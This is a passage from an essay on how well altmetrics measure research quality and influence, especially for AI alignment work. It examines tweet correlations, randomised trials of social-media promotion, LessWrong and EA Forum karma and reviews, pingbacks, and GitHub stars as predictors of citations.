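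Mendeley reader counts were the best altmetric in most fields, with correlations above 0.5 in three of them. Correlations for tweet counts averaged 0.18 across all fields and exceeded 0.3 in eight. Correlations for news stories also exceeded 0.3 in eight fields but were generally weaker than those for tweets. Blogs passed 0.3 in five fields and Facebook posts in three. Correlations for Reddit and Wikipedia mentions were weak nearly everywhere, probably because such mentions are so rare. The indicators generally worked best in health and the physical sciences and worst in the arts and humanities.

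Citation counts followed the experts' scores more closely than Mendeley reader counts did in every field except business and management and the field that covers media and library studies. Reader counts were a close second, and people save a paper long before they publish anything that cites it, so Thelwall and colleagues recommend using reader counts when a paper is too new to have citations.

These correlations are much higher than earlier ones. For the UK's previous assessment, *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?* (2017) reports 0.19 for Mendeley readers and 0.07 for tweets. But that analysis used articles from 2008, three years before Altmetric existed, so many mentions were probably missing.

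The computer science results are the closest to alignment, and they are less encouraging. Thelwall and colleagues describe Mendeley's correlation there as relatively low, and suspect this is because computer scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that makes Mendeley less useful. Matching articles to Altmetric records was also a problem, because Altmetric had sometimes filed an article under the DOI of its arXiv preprint, so a search for the journal's DOI found nothing. The Mendeley comparison included 2,504 computer science articles from four years, but the Altmetric comparison included only 1,749 from five years. The study also left out conference papers, where most machine learning research appears.

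Universities submitted only their best work, so the study had few weak articles, which probably lowered the correlations. But British academics are heavy users of social media, so the correlations may be lower elsewhere. "Significance" includes a work's influence on other scholars, so an article may score higher partly because it is well known. Even a high correlation would therefore not show that widely shared articles are more often correct. Thelwall and colleagues say that none of the correlations is strong enough to support the claim that altmetrics measure quality.

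### What a correlation of 0.3 is good for

Take two papers at random from the same field and year. If tweets and quality both follow a bell curve and have a rank correlation of ρ, the chance that the paper with more tweets is also the better one is

P = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))

For ρ = 0.3 this gives 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The average correlation for tweets, 0.18, gives 56 per cent, and 0.5 gives 67 per cent. These figures are rough because real scores have only four levels and many ties, but they show that a tweet count is a poor guide to the quality of any one paper. On the same assumptions, only about 22 per cent of the most-tweeted tenth of papers belong to the best tenth, roughly twice the 10 per cent expected by chance.

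A correlation of 0.3 is more useful for comparing large groups of papers than individual ones. If you split a field into its more-tweeted and less-tweeted halves and draw ten papers from each, the ten from the more-tweeted half will have the higher average quality about 88 per cent of the time. With a hundred papers from each half, this rises to more than 99.9 per cent, because chance differences between individual papers mostly cancel out.

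Accidental differences in online attention cancel out across many papers only if they are random. Suppose a company's communications team gets every one of its papers an extra two hundred tweets. Comparing a hundred of those papers with a hundred by independent researchers would then measure publicity as well as quality, and a larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. This is a serious problem in alignment research, since some of its authors work for famous AI companies and others publish alone under pseudonyms.

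Mainstream news coverage favours prestigious universities more than social media coverage or citations do. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) followed 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019. The top 50 universities published 21.3 per cent of the articles and received 42.7 per cent of the mainstream news coverage, compared with 30.5 per cent of the social media coverage and 31.3 per cent of the citations. The Attention Score gives a news story many times the weight of a tweet, so it gives the most weight to the channel that most favours prestigious institutions. Only 3.3 per cent of the articles appeared in mainstream news and 27.5 per cent on Twitter, so these indicators are zero for most papers.

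### Does promotion cause citations?

Papers with more tweets also tend to have more citations. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* reports this for 1,599 articles from 20 journals, although the number of tweets mattered only about a fifth as much as the time since publication. Tweets may bring in readers who later cite the paper, or interesting papers may attract both tweets and citations, an explanation sometimes called "good papers are good". Yang and colleagues found that coverage within the year of publication already favours papers that later become highly cited, but this fits either explanation.

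A randomised trial can separate the effect of promotion from the effect of a paper's quality. If researchers choose at random which papers to promote, the promoted papers will on average be no better than the rest, so a later difference in citations must come from the promotion or from chance.

Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, ran a trial through the Thoracic Surgery Social Media Network, which leading heart and chest surgery journals set up. They randomly assigned 112 research papers to be promoted or not, as Davis (2020) described in *Intention to Tweet*. The network tweeted four papers a day from accounts with about 53,000 combined followers. After a year, the promoted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

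This is an enormous effect for a few tweets, and Davis did not believe it. The surgeons would not give him their data, which they called their intellectual property, so he rebuilt the dataset from a list of papers in one of their earlier articles. He reported in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (2020) that he found no advantage for the tweeted papers in any year. Luc and two colleagues replied that he had counted citations at a different time and that they stood by their results. Davis had the better argument, because citations do not disappear and a lead of 2.4 citations after one year should still have been visible later. Without the original data, though, nobody can say what produced the difference.

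Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, designed their trial to resemble ordinary tweeting. The researchers were eleven life scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers, and each covered a journal in their own field. Once a month, the coordinator picked five new articles at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one in their usual style, without telling followers about the experiment, and the other four served as controls. After ten rounds, the team had 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

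In the five journals with daily figures, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the first day and 2.6 times as often on the second. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 105 per cent more tweets and an Attention Score 81 per cent higher, but only 7 per cent more citations in Web of Science and 12 per cent more in Google Scholar. To test whether chance could explain the citation gaps, the team shuffled the labels "tweeted" and "control" 100,000 times within each group of five papers. Shuffling produced gaps at least as large more than 15 per cent of the time, so the team could not conclude that tweeting had increased citations.

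It could not conclude that tweeting had no effect either. The gap in Google Scholar citations was about 1.4 per paper, and each tweet brought an average of 18 clicks to the paper. For tweeting to explain the whole gap, about one click in 13 would have had to produce a citation, unless other people's later tweets brought in many more readers. That rate seems high, but an effect half as large is quite possible.

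Two other trials also followed articles for a year or more. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* tested a single post from a journal's own account, and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a similar test called #TweetTheJournal. Branch and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments, listed in the table by journal name.

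| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130 | journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years; not significant |
| ESC cardiology journals | 694 | Twitter, plus a day of free access | 12 per cent more; not significant in a later reanalysis |
| Luc and colleagues | 112 | repeated tweets from a network of accounts | gain of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year; disputed |
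| *Cephalalgia* | 48 | press releases, graphics, social media, news, blogs | 11 to 19 per cent more after two years; significant in two of three databases |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | one tweet by a well-followed scientist | 7 to 12 per cent more after three years; not significant |
| *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* | 177 | one post by the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years; not significant |
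| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* | 162 | posts on Twitter/X | median of 1 in both groups after about one year |

No other trial found a gain nearly as large as the one Luc and colleagues reported. Most of the results in the table are consistent with a real increase of around 10 per cent, because citation counts vary so much that trials of this size would usually miss it. Tweets alone may also not be enough to produce such an increase. The *Cephalalgia* campaign was the most intensive, and the free access in the cardiology trial could have raised citations by itself.

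The evidence about attention is much firmer. The tweets by Branch and colleagues clearly raised Attention Scores. In #TweetTheJournal, promotion raised the median score from 1 to 4 but did not increase the number of Mendeley readers. The score therefore depends partly on whether someone with followers happened to post about the paper, and people can raise it deliberately. Promotion may be less effective at increasing Mendeley readers because each reader has to decide to save the paper.

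### Popular accounts in AI

All seven trials used medical or life science journals. AI researchers read preprints within days and spend more time on X, so promotion might matter more to them. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared between December 2018 and October 2023 by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, whose accounts many AI researchers follow. They couldn't randomise which papers were shared, so they paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and venue. They also matched the papers on number of authors, how often those authors were cited, and the subject of the title and abstract.

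The 6,890 papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matched papers. For the 955 papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. The two results are not independent, because AK had also shared 65 per cent of the papers Komatsuzaki shared. Accumulated citations did not lead to the sharing, since half the papers were tweeted within 24 hours of their release and 95 per cent within a week, before almost anyone could have cited them.

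The obvious objection is that both men choose what to share, and they may simply be good at it. Weissburg and colleagues tested this with the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. They found both scores for 939 of their pairs and saw no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They then used the review scores to adjust their estimate of the effect:

effect = E[Y − N | shared] − E[Y − N | not shared]

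Here Y is 1 if a paper's citations exceed some threshold and 0 otherwise, N is defined the same way for its review score, and E is the average. The formula subtracts shared papers' advantage in review scores from their advantage in citations, on the reasoning that a tweet cannot have affected the reviews. Without the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than unshared ones to be in the upper half by citations, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced the estimates, but all remained above zero.

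This works only if whatever made the papers attractive to AK and Komatsuzaki affected reviewers and later citations equally. There are good reasons to doubt that, because a paper may come with a downloadable model, come from a closely watched laboratory, or cover a subject that is about to become fashionable. Each of these would appeal to a curator and bring in citations, but reviewers might give little or no credit for it. Weissburg and colleagues themselves list novelty and hype among the things they could not observe. Matching makes paired papers alike in the respects the researchers measured, whereas random assignment would on average balance the others too.

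Some of the difference is probably a real effect of sharing. These accounts have much larger audiences than those in the trials, and AI researchers have more new papers than they can read, so what they read depends partly on what they happen to see. But the doubling of citations is better treated as an upper limit on the effect than as an estimate of it. A trial could measure the effect if the people running one of the accounts agreed to choose at random which of two equally promising papers to share.

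### Changing platforms

Most of this evidence describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Thelwall and colleagues collected their data in spring 2022. In 2023, the company ended the free data access many researchers had depended on and changed its name to X. Many academics moved some or all of their posting to Bluesky, a similar network.

When Altmetric began to include Bluesky posts in its Attention Score, the network had more than 23 million users, according to Information Today's *Altmetric adds Bluesky social media as a research attention source*. Digital Science announced the addition of podcasts in October 2025, in *Podcasts now count towards research impact in world first for Altmetric*. Each addition makes the score more complete but harder to compare over time. A preprint from 2026 can collect points from sources that did not count in 2019, and a researcher who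 posts the same link on X and Bluesky may now count twice. No study like Thelwall and colleagues' exists for Bluesky, so the correlations for tweets may not apply to it.

Independent researchers now find altmetrics harder to check. Priem and colleagues had promised that altmetrics would be open, including the data and the programs that interpret them. *Representing Research Attention as Contextually Structured Flows* (Rodrigues, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Digital Science access programme, whose licence does not allow the raw records to be published.

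### Objections to a single number

Rodrigues and colleagues object to using a single count because two papers can receive the same number of mentions in very different ways. During the pandemic, for example, some preliminary findings drew intense attention immediately, while earlier work on mRNA vaccines had built up an audience over years. To capture these differences, the researchers trained a model to represent each paper by the language, platforms and timing of its mentions.

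Rodrigues and colleagues tested the model with analogies on computer science papers. Given papers A, B and C, the model had to find a paper D that differed from C in the way B differed from A. They scored each method by how far down the list it ranked the right paper, where guessing would score 0.5 and lower is better. Simple counts scored 0.490 and the best version of the model scored 0.458. The improvement was small, and most of it came from one of the five kinds of paper in the test. The analogies also came from patterns in the attention itself, so the test does not show that the model is any better at detecting use or effects on the world. The result also does not apply to most papers, because only 2,484 of the original 113,789 computer science articles had enough varied attention to analyse.

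Dorta-González and Dorta-González (2026), in *Citation of scientific evidence from video description*, provide simpler evidence that the kinds of attention differ. In 81,302 biotechnology papers, they found that YouTube videos tended to cite papers with more news stories and Wikipedia mentions. Once they allowed for that coverage, papers with more citations in journals, patents and policy documents appeared in slightly fewer videos, by about 0.1 per cent for each journal citation. A total that counts videos and policy documents together combines two audiences with different interests and cannot show which of them a paper reached.

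### How far the findings reach

Almost none of this research covers alignment forums. Three of the studies could not have included LessWrong posts, because Thelwall and colleagues removed articles without a DOI, Yang and colleagues started from journal articles in OpenAlex, and Weissburg and colleagues needed a complete Semantic Scholar record for each paper. The Weissburg study probably includes some alignment preprints, but it does not report on them separately.

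Altmetrics findings about tweets may not apply to Alignment Forum votes. Tweets can come from anyone, including automated accounts, while the people who vote on the forum are mostly a small group of specialists. Their votes might reflect expert judgement more closely than tweets do, or they might mainly reflect the author's standing among people who know one another.

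## What do forum votes, links and yearly reviews measure?

Every post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum has a karma score, the net total of its readers' votes. Karma covers the forum posts that citation databases and Altmetric miss, which makes it the easiest indicator to find for this kind of work. The *LessWrong FAQ* asks users to upvote a post if they want to see more like it and downvote it if they want to see less. Users may want more posts like it because it is correct, useful or enjoyable, and the score does not separate these reasons.

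### How karma is computed

Readers cast a normal vote with one click, or a strong vote by holding the button down. The weight of a vote depends on the voter's own karma, which is the total score of everything that person has posted. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. Strong votes vary much more, as these steps from LessWrong's *vote strength* show:

| Voter's own karma | Points for a strong vote |
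|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 175,000 | 14 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users reach 6 points fairly quickly, most long-term users have 8 or 9, and a few have as many as 14. A post's score is then

karma = Σ (weights of upvotes) − Σ (weights of downvotes)

Two posts can have the same karma even if far more readers voted for one of them. Suppose an author with 10,000 karma publishes a post. It starts with 9 points because the software casts an author's own strong upvote by default. Fourteen readers bring it to 100: nine with similar karma give it strong upvotes (81 points), and five others with more than 1,000 karma give it normal ones (10 points). A newcomer's post starts with 1 point and also reaches 100, but with normal upvotes from 81 readers, of whom 63 are new users (63 points) and 18 have more than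 1,000 karma (36 points).

A post's karma doesn't show how many downvotes it received. If all votes have the same weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same karma as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. Hovering over the score shows the number of votes, which is enough to tell these two posts apart, but not who voted or how strongly.

The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, runs on the same software and also weights votes. In its thread *overall karma vs agreement karma*, one user proposed that no more than half of a post's upvotes should count as strong, because people naturally read high karma as broad support.

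Most readers do not vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that about 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote. The share on LessWrong is probably higher, but its staff also describe voting as rare.

The Alignment Forum's software copies each post to LessWrong, where any user can vote on it. All votes count toward the post's LessWrong score, but only votes from people with Alignment Forum voting rights also count toward its separate Alignment Forum score. The forum launched in 2018 with only 50 to 100 members, so its score is the closest either site has to a measure of specialist opinion, although a few strong votes can change it a great deal. Nobody appears to have compared it with independent expert ratings, as Thelwall and colleagues did for tweets.

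### How karma brings readers

LessWrong ranks recent posts with a formula from the technology site Hacker News. Its general form is

rank score = karma / (age + c)^g

where c and g are constants. If g is 1, a post with twice the karma keeps the same rank score until it is about twice as old. The staff also adjust the ranking by subject. When AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else, they gave a default boost to posts about rationality and about how the world works. An alignment post without either label therefore needs more karma to reach the same place on the front page.

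*LW Frontpage Experiments!* (2024) says the main drawback of this formula is that it shows people almost nothing but recent posts. The staff began testing personal recommendations and later made a mixed list the default for logged-in users, with half the posts ranked by karma and age and half chosen based on each user's history. Karma now has less effect on which posts people see, and two posts with the same score may have had different audiences.

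*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* reports that an early version of the recommender increased clicks by 20 to 30 per cent in tests, mostly by showing people the most clickbait-like posts. Votes did little to correct this, because users rarely voted and seemed at least as willing to vote on clickbait as on other posts. The staff instead required half the recommended posts to be more than a year old, which reduced clicks but gave users a wider range of posts.

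### Early votes and later ones

Posts with more karma get more readers and therefore more votes, so one early vote can change a post's final score. Readers who see a high score may also think better of the post. Because good posts attract early votes too, researchers can separate these effects from quality only by assigning votes at random.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a social news site over five months, as MIT News reported. A random upvote made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by an average of 25 per cent. Other users corrected the rating after a random downvote.

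That site sorted comments only by time, so an upvote did not move a comment up the page. Reddit sorts by score, and LessWrong's formula partly does too. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* reports that one random upvote raised the average final score of Reddit posts. One random downvote lowered it, but did not reduce a post's chance of reaching a very high score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes Reddit experiments on 93,019 posts and 128,316 comments, some of which received their random vote only after a delay. These results may not apply to LessWrong, whose smaller and more stable group of voters may pay less attention to the existing score or more to who wrote the post.

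*LW anchoring experiment*, by Gwern, describes a small experiment on LessWrong in 2012. After publishing a post, authors tossed a coin to decide whether a second account would comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", with a generic reason such as "very interesting" or "not enough math". Nobody cast the vote the comment mentioned. A month later, the eight posts with a favourable comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged 21.

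One very popular post accounts for about half of that gap. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent if that post is excluded. The result is weak evidence of an effect, and the experiment is far too small to establish one.

### What attracts votes

The EA Forum's staff noticed that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma. Their explanation was that specialists in forecasting, animal welfare and global health each vote on posts in their own subject, but everyone has an opinion about the community. Most votes are upvotes, so more voters usually means more karma.

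Suppose 1,000 people open a post about the forum's culture and 100 upvote it, while 60 people open a technical proof and 40 upvote it. If each vote is worth 1 point, the culture post scores 100 and the proof scores 40, even though only a tenth of the post's readers upvoted it, compared with two thirds of the proof's. Some users have suggested dividing votes by views to correct this. One commenter who could see the view counts opposed publishing them, arguing that authors would start writing to attract views.

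Being easy to read also helps a post get karma. One LessWrong author spent about a month of full-time work on two posts, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that took him a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. He thought most people found the technical details in the long projects dull, while the quick posts had stories and wild speculation. Five posts by one person are weak evidence, but a researcher who wanted karma would draw the wrong lesson from them, that quick speculation is better than detailed technical work. The author jokingly advised anyone who wanted more karma to choose a clickbait title, join a current argument and repeat what the community already believes.

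An argument brings readers from both sides, although their votes partly cancel out. Reddit has a formula for finding such posts, which an analysis of EA Forum posts from 2014 to March 2021 borrowed. For a post with more upvotes (U) than downvotes (D),

controversy = (U + D)^(D/U)

A post with 50 upvotes and 1 downvote scores 1.08 for controversy, and one with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 2.27. Average controversy on the forum was low and fell after a peak in 2018. Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or individuals. Readers could not identify these posts from karma alone, because a divided audience can produce the same karma as a small one.

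Community taste can also affect the scores of uncontroversial posts. *Meta*, an old LessWrong post, reports its author's impression that excellent criticism of the site's usual views scored well and poor defences of them scored badly. Between these extremes, comments against the majority seemed to score lower than comments of similar quality that agreed with it. This is one person's impression, based on their own judgement of comment quality. But vote weights could make such a bias last, because users who please the community gain karma and therefore more voting power over later posts. Well-known authors also start with an advantage from their own strong upvote and have followers who will notice a new post.

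Karma has also grown over time. The EA Forum gave each vote one point until late 2018, when it introduced strong votes and gave some users' votes extra weight. It did not recalculate old votes, and the number of readers kept growing. The analysis of posts up to 2021 adjusted for this by dividing each post's karma by the average for the month it was published. A post from 2014 came first on that measure, and three of the top 15 were from 2015. The correction is imperfect because people can still find an old post years later and vote on it at the new rates. An uncorrected list is worse because it favours recent posts regardless of quality.

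### The LessWrong Review

In the annual LessWrong Review, users reassess posts after at least a year. In the review of 2024 posts, those with two positive preliminary votes advanced to a month of discussion, and those that also had at least one written review then advanced to the final vote. The reviewers were volunteers who chose which posts to review, unlike conference reviewers.

Each voter had 500 points to spend. A vote of strength s cost

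s(s + 1)/2

points, so a vote of 1 cost 1 point, a 4 cost 10 and a 9 cost 45. Someone could give eleven posts a 9 or fifty posts a 4. This makes it expensive to put all one's support behind a few favourites. The staff then multiplied each vote by the user's strong-vote weight, so a 9 from a user with a weight of 9 added 81 to the total, compared with 27 from a user with a weight of 3. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that an earlier rule simply gave triple weight to everyone with at least 1,000 karma. The staff replaced it because the cut-off was arbitrary, but kept the differences modest because karma was "still a pretty messy indicator".

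| | 2023 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected for "Best of LessWrong" | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |

About 1 per cent of the 2024 posts were selected. Most of the others were never nominated, which could mean that users thought little of them or had forgotten them. Only 135 of the 363 voters cast six or more votes, so the order of the 196 finalists depended heavily on a small group.

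The delay corrects some of karma's faults. After a year, a post no longer benefits from the excitement or heated argument surrounding its publication, and other researchers have had time to test its claims or try its methods. The organisers also ask for specific reviews, such as an account of how a post changed the reviewer's plans. Such an account is direct testimony of influence, like Shanahan's statement about Janus, and is stronger evidence than the post's ranking.

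But the same community votes both times, and its earlier votes determine the weights. People can only judge posts they have read, and high-karma posts have had more readers. If most users share a mistaken assumption, waiting a year may not expose it. The Review also does not consult the outside researchers, engineers or officials whom a post may have influenced.

The 2023 results show why the review's ranking should not be read as a list of the most influential alignment research. The post for Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", which led to a lot of work on sparse autoencoders, came 74th and missed the top 50, while "Guide to rationalist interior decorating" came 27th. Voters were choosing what they valued on a general discussion site, and they may have given less credit to work first published elsewhere.

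Some users also doubt that the Review is good at finding errors. One commenter called for an "anti-review" of posts that were once popular but turned out to be false or useless. Another replied that the difference between a post's karma and its Review result already gives such a list. A critical review can also put a post into the final vote when nobody else has reviewed it, so a critic may do better to stay silent.

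Written criticism can still be visible. The winner of LessWrong's review for 2023 was a post on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. LessWrong displays a critical response by the researcher John Wentworth alongside the post, and readers learn more from that disagreement than from the post's first-place ranking.

### Does karma agree with later judgements?

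In the first Review, which covered posts from 2018, karma had a Pearson correlation of 0.355 with the later vote total across about 75 finalists. Pearson's coefficient uses the actual scores instead of their order, so one extreme post can change it a lot. Excluding a post that users had heavily downvoted because of its author raised the correlation to 0.425.

With so few posts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.22 to 0.60. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.425 would mean that, of two posts, the one with more karma also did better in the Review about 64 per cent of the time. Karma therefore helps somewhat to predict Review results, but many popular posts do worse a year later than less popular ones.

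The true relationship could be stronger, because the comparison left out the other 1,400 or so posts from 2018. It could also be weaker, because many of the same people voted both times and had mostly read the popular posts. Because of this overlap, the figure can't be compared with the correlations that Thelwall and colleagues found, where the experts who judged the articles were not the people who had tweeted about them.

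Users noticed that the relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that. This might be because early votes attract later ones, or because the voting rules changed. Before June 2018, when LessWrong introduced the choice between normal and strong votes, everyone had to vote at full strength.

Two estimates from the EA Forum are similar. In *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, Grilo (2022) quotes a correlation of 0.47 between posts' karma, adjusted for its growth over time, and their positions in the forum's Decade Review, but gives no sample size. The Decade Review was also a vote by the forum's own community, so this correlation has the same weakness as the LessWrong figure.

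Grilo then compared karma with estimated impact. The researcher Nuño Sempere had estimated the value of the first ten winners of the EA Forum Prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", a scale on which a particularly valuable paper counts as 1 and an excellent blog post as 0.01. Grilo used eight of these posts and found a correlation of about 0.4, with a p-value of about 0.3. This means that if karma and estimated impact were unrelated, samples of eight would show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten.

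The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the eight posts are compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship or a negative one. In a sample this small, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. All eight posts had also won prizes, and the impact figures were one person's estimates. Grilo called the predictions from his fitted line "quite poor". The line gave a thoughtful comment 67.0 karma and a good blog post 67.3, although the post was worth ten times as much on Sempere's scale.

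### Karma as a filter

Defenders of karma mostly claim that it helps readers choose among posts, not that it measures impact. LessWrong had almost 5,000 new posts in 2024. One of the EA Forum staff who had criticised the bias toward community posts wrote that karma's main purpose was to order the front page and suggest what to read. She did not need a post that was a thousand times more useful to have a thousand times more karma.

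Another user defended the reward for accessible writing on similar grounds, arguing that a general reader can expect to follow a high-karma post and get something out of it. She accepted that good technical posts often score low because few people can judge them, but thought that few high-scoring posts were poor. On this view, readers can use karma to find posts but should not dismiss a post because its score is low.

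Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagrees about the high scores. He wrote that once or twice a month he saw a fairly highly upvoted post whose argument was clearly wrong, even judged by what its author probably knew. He sometimes explained the error in a comment, and at least some of those posts then lost karma. This suggests that voters had missed the mistake and were willing to correct their votes. But Shah did not have time to do this for every post, so readers cannot assume that a high-scoring post has survived expert scrutiny.

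Supporters of giving some people stronger votes mainly argue that it protects the site. LessWrong users recall that one purpose was to stop a rush of newcomers from changing the site's culture. In the EA Forum thread *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant argued that weighted votes help make moderation sustainable, and usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero. Another complained that a few heavy downvotes could bury a reasonable comment, and wanted a smaller gap between a new user's strong vote, worth 2, and an established user's, worth 8.

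A karma system that keeps out spam may also hide competent dissent. Karma is easiest to defend as a guide to what to read this week. It is much harder to defend when a funder or employer treats it as a measure of someone's research, because researchers are then rewarded for being accessible and suiting the community's taste rather than for the quality of their work.

### Pingbacks

A pingback is a link to a post from another post on the same site, so it works like a citation inside the forum. It takes more effort than a vote, and anyone can read the linking post to see how its author used the earlier work. LessWrong's staff ranked the posts of 2022 by pingbacks, listing each post's pingback count and the total karma of the posts that linked to it. Janus's "Simulators" was near the top.

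Link counts and total pingback karma can rank posts differently. A post linked from twelve 20-karma posts has a total pingback karma of 240, while a post linked from three 100-karma posts has 300. Weighting links by karma reduces the effect of links from posts that hardly anyone valued, but it also brings in karma's biases toward popular subjects and famous authors.

Pingbacks don't include references from outside the site. LessWrong counts links to nostalgebraist's logit lens post from other forum posts, but not the reference in the tuned lens paper. Similarly, the role-play article in *Nature* would not have added to the pingback count for "Simulators" unless someone also wrote about it on LessWrong.

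A pingback doesn't always show uptake either, because authors also link to posts they are attacking, to their own earlier work and to background reading. A post that everyone disputes can collect as many links as one that everyone builds on. Some authors also use a familiar idea without linking to its source, as with hidden citations in physics. Pingbacks are most useful as a list of posts to read, since a total can't separate posts that apply a method from those that only mention it.

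## What do code repositories and downloads measure?

Research that comes with software can leave more direct evidence of use than a pingback, because people usually have to download code before running it. AI researchers commonly share their code on GitHub, a website where developers store software and collaborate on it. Each project's page and files are called a repository. They share trained models and datasets on Hugging Face, a similar site for machine learning, and Python software on PyPI, an index from which installation programs such as pip download packages.

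### What people do to leave each trace

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a repository with one click. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) explains that people do this to show appreciation or to bookmark the repository. Neither requires running the code, and earlier studies found only a moderate relationship between stars and actual use.

A fork is a copy of a repository in another user's account. Developers often make one to change the code, but someone can also fork a project and never open it again. An issue is a bug report, question or request, and opening one normally means the user has at least tried the software. Submitting a change to the code, known as a pull request, takes more work than opening an issue. But the number of issues is hard to interpret because buggy software attracts more of them.

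A README is the text that introduces a repository. Its author may mention a paper because the code implements the paper's method, or because the repository is a long reading list.

The best evidence of uptake is a dependent, which is a package or repository that lists the code among the software it needs. Its developer chose to build on the code, and anyone can look up who the developer is and what they made. But a public list of dependents leaves out companies that use the code privately and people who copy a few lines into their own program.

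### Can GitHub predict citations?

In *GitScholar*, Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether activity on GitHub can identify papers that will become highly cited. They found about 444,000 repositories whose README contained the word "arxiv", extracted the papers each one mentioned, and linked the repositories to a collection of about 558,000 papers from arXiv's sections on artificial intelligence, machine learning, language and computer vision. They dated every star, fork, issue, pull request and mention so they could reconstruct the information available on any given day.

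The researchers trained a neural network on papers from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on 94,525 papers published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each week after a paper's publication, the network predicted how many citations the paper would have when it was a year old. The researchers compared the 1,000 papers with the highest predictions with the 1,000 that turned out to have the most citations:

precision = (number of papers on both lists) / 1,000

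Random guessing would find about 11 of the 1,000, a precision of 1 per cent. The researchers' strongest baseline used each paper's citations so far and its authors' publication records. Adding GitHub data raised precision by up to 12 percentage points, so the network found up to 120 more of the top papers. GitHub data helped most in the first weeks after publication, before most papers had any citations, and became less useful as citations accumulated.

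GitHub data also predicted citations at least as well as the authors' records did. Famous authors probably attract more stars too, so GitHub data may still give them some advantage over unknown researchers.

Of the AI papers, 23 per cent had no mention in any GitHub repository within a year of publication, and almost none of these were among the most cited 1 per cent. In physics, almost half of the highly cited papers were missing from GitHub. Absence from GitHub is therefore a fairly good sign that a paper will not be among the most cited in AI, but not in physics.

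### Stars and Twitter likes

Guandalino and colleagues also compared GitHub stars with Twitter likes, using tweets from 2010 to 2019 that contained the word "arXiv". Nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, and they had written about 58 per cent of the tweets. Some bots tweeted every new paper in a category. Removing the 30 most active bots left 70,000 tweets about 52,000 papers. The researchers added up the likes on all the tweets about each paper and the stars on all the repositories that mentioned it, then calculated each total's rank correlation with citations a year later.

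| Indicator | All papers in the sample | Papers with at least one like or star |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter likes, 2019 data | −0.103 | 0.035 |
| GitHub stars, 2019 data | 0.259 | 0.272 |
| GitHub stars, AI papers from June 2024 to June 2025 | 0.374 | not reported |

Likes correlated negatively with later citations because many papers with no likes went on to receive many citations. Excluding papers with no likes made the correlation slightly positive, while excluding papers with no stars made little difference to the GitHub result. A bot's tweet can bring a paper into the Twitter data, so a paper with no likes may not have reached human readers there. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining bots caused the negative correlation or some influential academics were unpopular on Twitter.

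The age of the papers may also have affected these results, because the 2019 data apparently mixed papers from different years. A paper from 2012 had years to collect citations but came out when fewer researchers were on Twitter to like it, so such papers would lower the correlation for likes. They could also raise the correlation for stars, since older papers have had more time to collect both GitHub mentions and citations.

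The rise in correlation from 0.259 to 0.374 may mean that GitHub has become a more reliable indicator, as Guandalino and colleagues infer, but the two samples differ. The 2019 sample contained only papers that a repository had mentioned, while the later one contained all AI papers from a single year. For the later sample, the researchers counted stars on 17 June 2025, when the oldest papers were already a year old. Part of the correlation is therefore between stars and citations from the same period, and doesn't show that stars predict later citations.

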